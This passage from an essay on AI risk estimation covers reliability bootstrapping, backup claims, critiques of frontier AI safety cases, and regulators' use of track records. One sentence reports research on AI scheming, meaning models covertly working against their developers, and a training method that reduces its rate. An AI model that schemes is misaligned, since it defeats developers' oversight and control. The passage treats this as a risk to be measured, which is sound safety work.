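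Safe operation gradually lowers the bound. Suppose the doubt about the claimed rate is D and the system has completed N safe flights. The worst remaining possibility is a fault that strikes about once in N flights. Such a fault would have a 37% chance of not having struck yet, so it adds about 0.37 × D/N to the risk of the next flight. Bishop and colleagues calculate that, with 20% doubt about a claimed rate of one in 100,000, about 1,000 safe flights bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

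Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* describes how airlines use this. A new type of aircraft enters service in small numbers, so flight tests only need to support a claim about the first six months. Experience from those months then supports a claim about the next six, when more aircraft are flying. If something goes wrong, regulators ground the fleet while engineers fix the problem, as they did with the Boeing 787.

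By the same formula, an agent whose engineers have a 1% doubt would need about 3,700 safe runs before its risk on the next run fell to one in a million. That is far fewer than three million, but it covers only a single run. Over the next 3,700 runs, the risk could still be as high as a quarter of the doubt, or 0.25%. To keep that risk to one in a million, the engineers' doubt would have to be about four in a million from the start, and no development method has a record that could justify such confidence.

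This gradual approach, which specialists call bootstrapping, therefore suits harms that people can survive and learn from, such as aircraft crashes, where it limits how many happen before someone finds the fault. It can't limit a catastrophe that happens only once, and it has to start again whenever a company replaces the model with one that differs in important ways.

A backup claim, which limits the risk if the main safety claim is wrong, is more useful at the start. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives an example in which 90% of new airliner types have an accident risk of at most one in 10 million per flight, and the other 10% have a risk of one in 100. A passenger who doesn't know which group a new type belongs to faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000. Suppose the engineers also claim that the risk is at most one in 10,000 even if their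 main claim is wrong. If this backup claim is certain, the passenger's risk falls to about one in 100,000. If it has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the risk is still only about one in 9,000.

Engineers can often find such a backup for a delivery robot. They might limit it to walking pace with a mechanical governor, which works whatever the robot has learned. Fault trees and statistical testing also carry over best to conventional parts like this. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing to demonstrate aircraft levels of reliability. An emergency stop may come close to those conditions, but the agent's own policy acts constantly, and nobody has the near-complete understanding of how the policy works that Bloomfield and Rushby consider essential.

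### Safety cases for AI

In AI, the usual proposal is to combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch one for a large language model. In their example, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. This is ten times stricter than the American natural gas standard for accidents of that size. The evidence they list includes tests of dangerous capabilities, reports from outside experts who try to misuse the model, and forecasts of how users might improve it after release.

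None of this evidence can directly measure a yearly probability of one in 10 million. That probability has to be inferred from the evidence, and each step in the argument adds doubt. If a safety case depends on 20 claims and each has a 1% chance of being false, there is up to a 20% chance that at least one is false.

Researchers have begun to quantify this doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes that a safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim, which leaves decision-makers asking how likely the claim is to be true. It therefore proposes stating confidence as a probability, and a way for developers to decide which possible flaws to investigate first. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) offers a method for calculating confidence in the whole argument from how its claims break down into smaller ones. These methods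 usefully make doubt explicit, but a calculation that starts from experts' 1% doubts will not justify a figure of one in a million.

The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a more basic complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the case before they design the system and maintain it until the system is retired. They list the hazards, eliminate those they can, reduce the others and record who accepted the remaining risk. Many AI safety cases instead begin with a finished model, and the argument for its safety is that tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of the decisions its engineers made throughout development, not merely because it passed its tests.

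They warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision someone has already made. They also find technical mistakes, such as a diagram that attaches evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks, with no argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

If tests alone can't establish a very low failure rate, most of the confidence must come from how developers built the system, so a safety case that leaves out training leaves out most of the possible support. This supports the main point that Feakins and colleagues make, but doing everything they ask would still not produce a numerical estimate of the risk. They expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with frontier AI, and doubt that formal methods can cope with large neural networks. Their own worked example uses "X%" in place of figures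 for how well each safeguard works. They mention a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research found could cut the risk of scheming, or covertly working against the developers, from over 10% to under 1%. Even if only one in 1,000 cases of scheming did harm, a 1% rate of scheming would leave a risk of one in 100,000.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that the older practice of making safety cases works. They report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, while critics say they create false assurance.

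### The temptation to estimate low

Koessler and colleagues warned about the pressure to estimate risk low. A company can give in to that pressure without lying, because people can easily mistake a requirement for a result when testing can't contradict the estimate. According to Strigini, Bev Littlewood began asking in the 1980s how Airbus had come to present a required failure probability of 10^-9 as fact in its sales talk.

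This is a good reason to distrust a single headline figure, but leaving out numbers would not remove the temptation. A company under pressure can call a risk "very low" even more easily than it can calculate that the risk is one in 10 million, and no later event will prove "very low" wrong.

A regulator could instead require three numbers: the claimed risk, the chance that the claim is wrong, and the highest plausible risk if it is. In Strigini's airliner example, lowering the claimed risk from one in 10 million to one in a billion would hardly change the total risk, so a company would gain little by understating it. Companies would instead be tempted to understate the chance that they are wrong, but regulators can check that against experience. If a hundred companies each say they are 99% sure and ten turn out to be wrong, regulators should treat the next company's 1% as closer to 10%.

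Bishop and colleagues recommend recording how often safety claims in an industry have been wrong and how badly. Aviation has decades of incident reports and compulsory repairs to draw on. AI developers have not yet published the probabilities needed for such a record.
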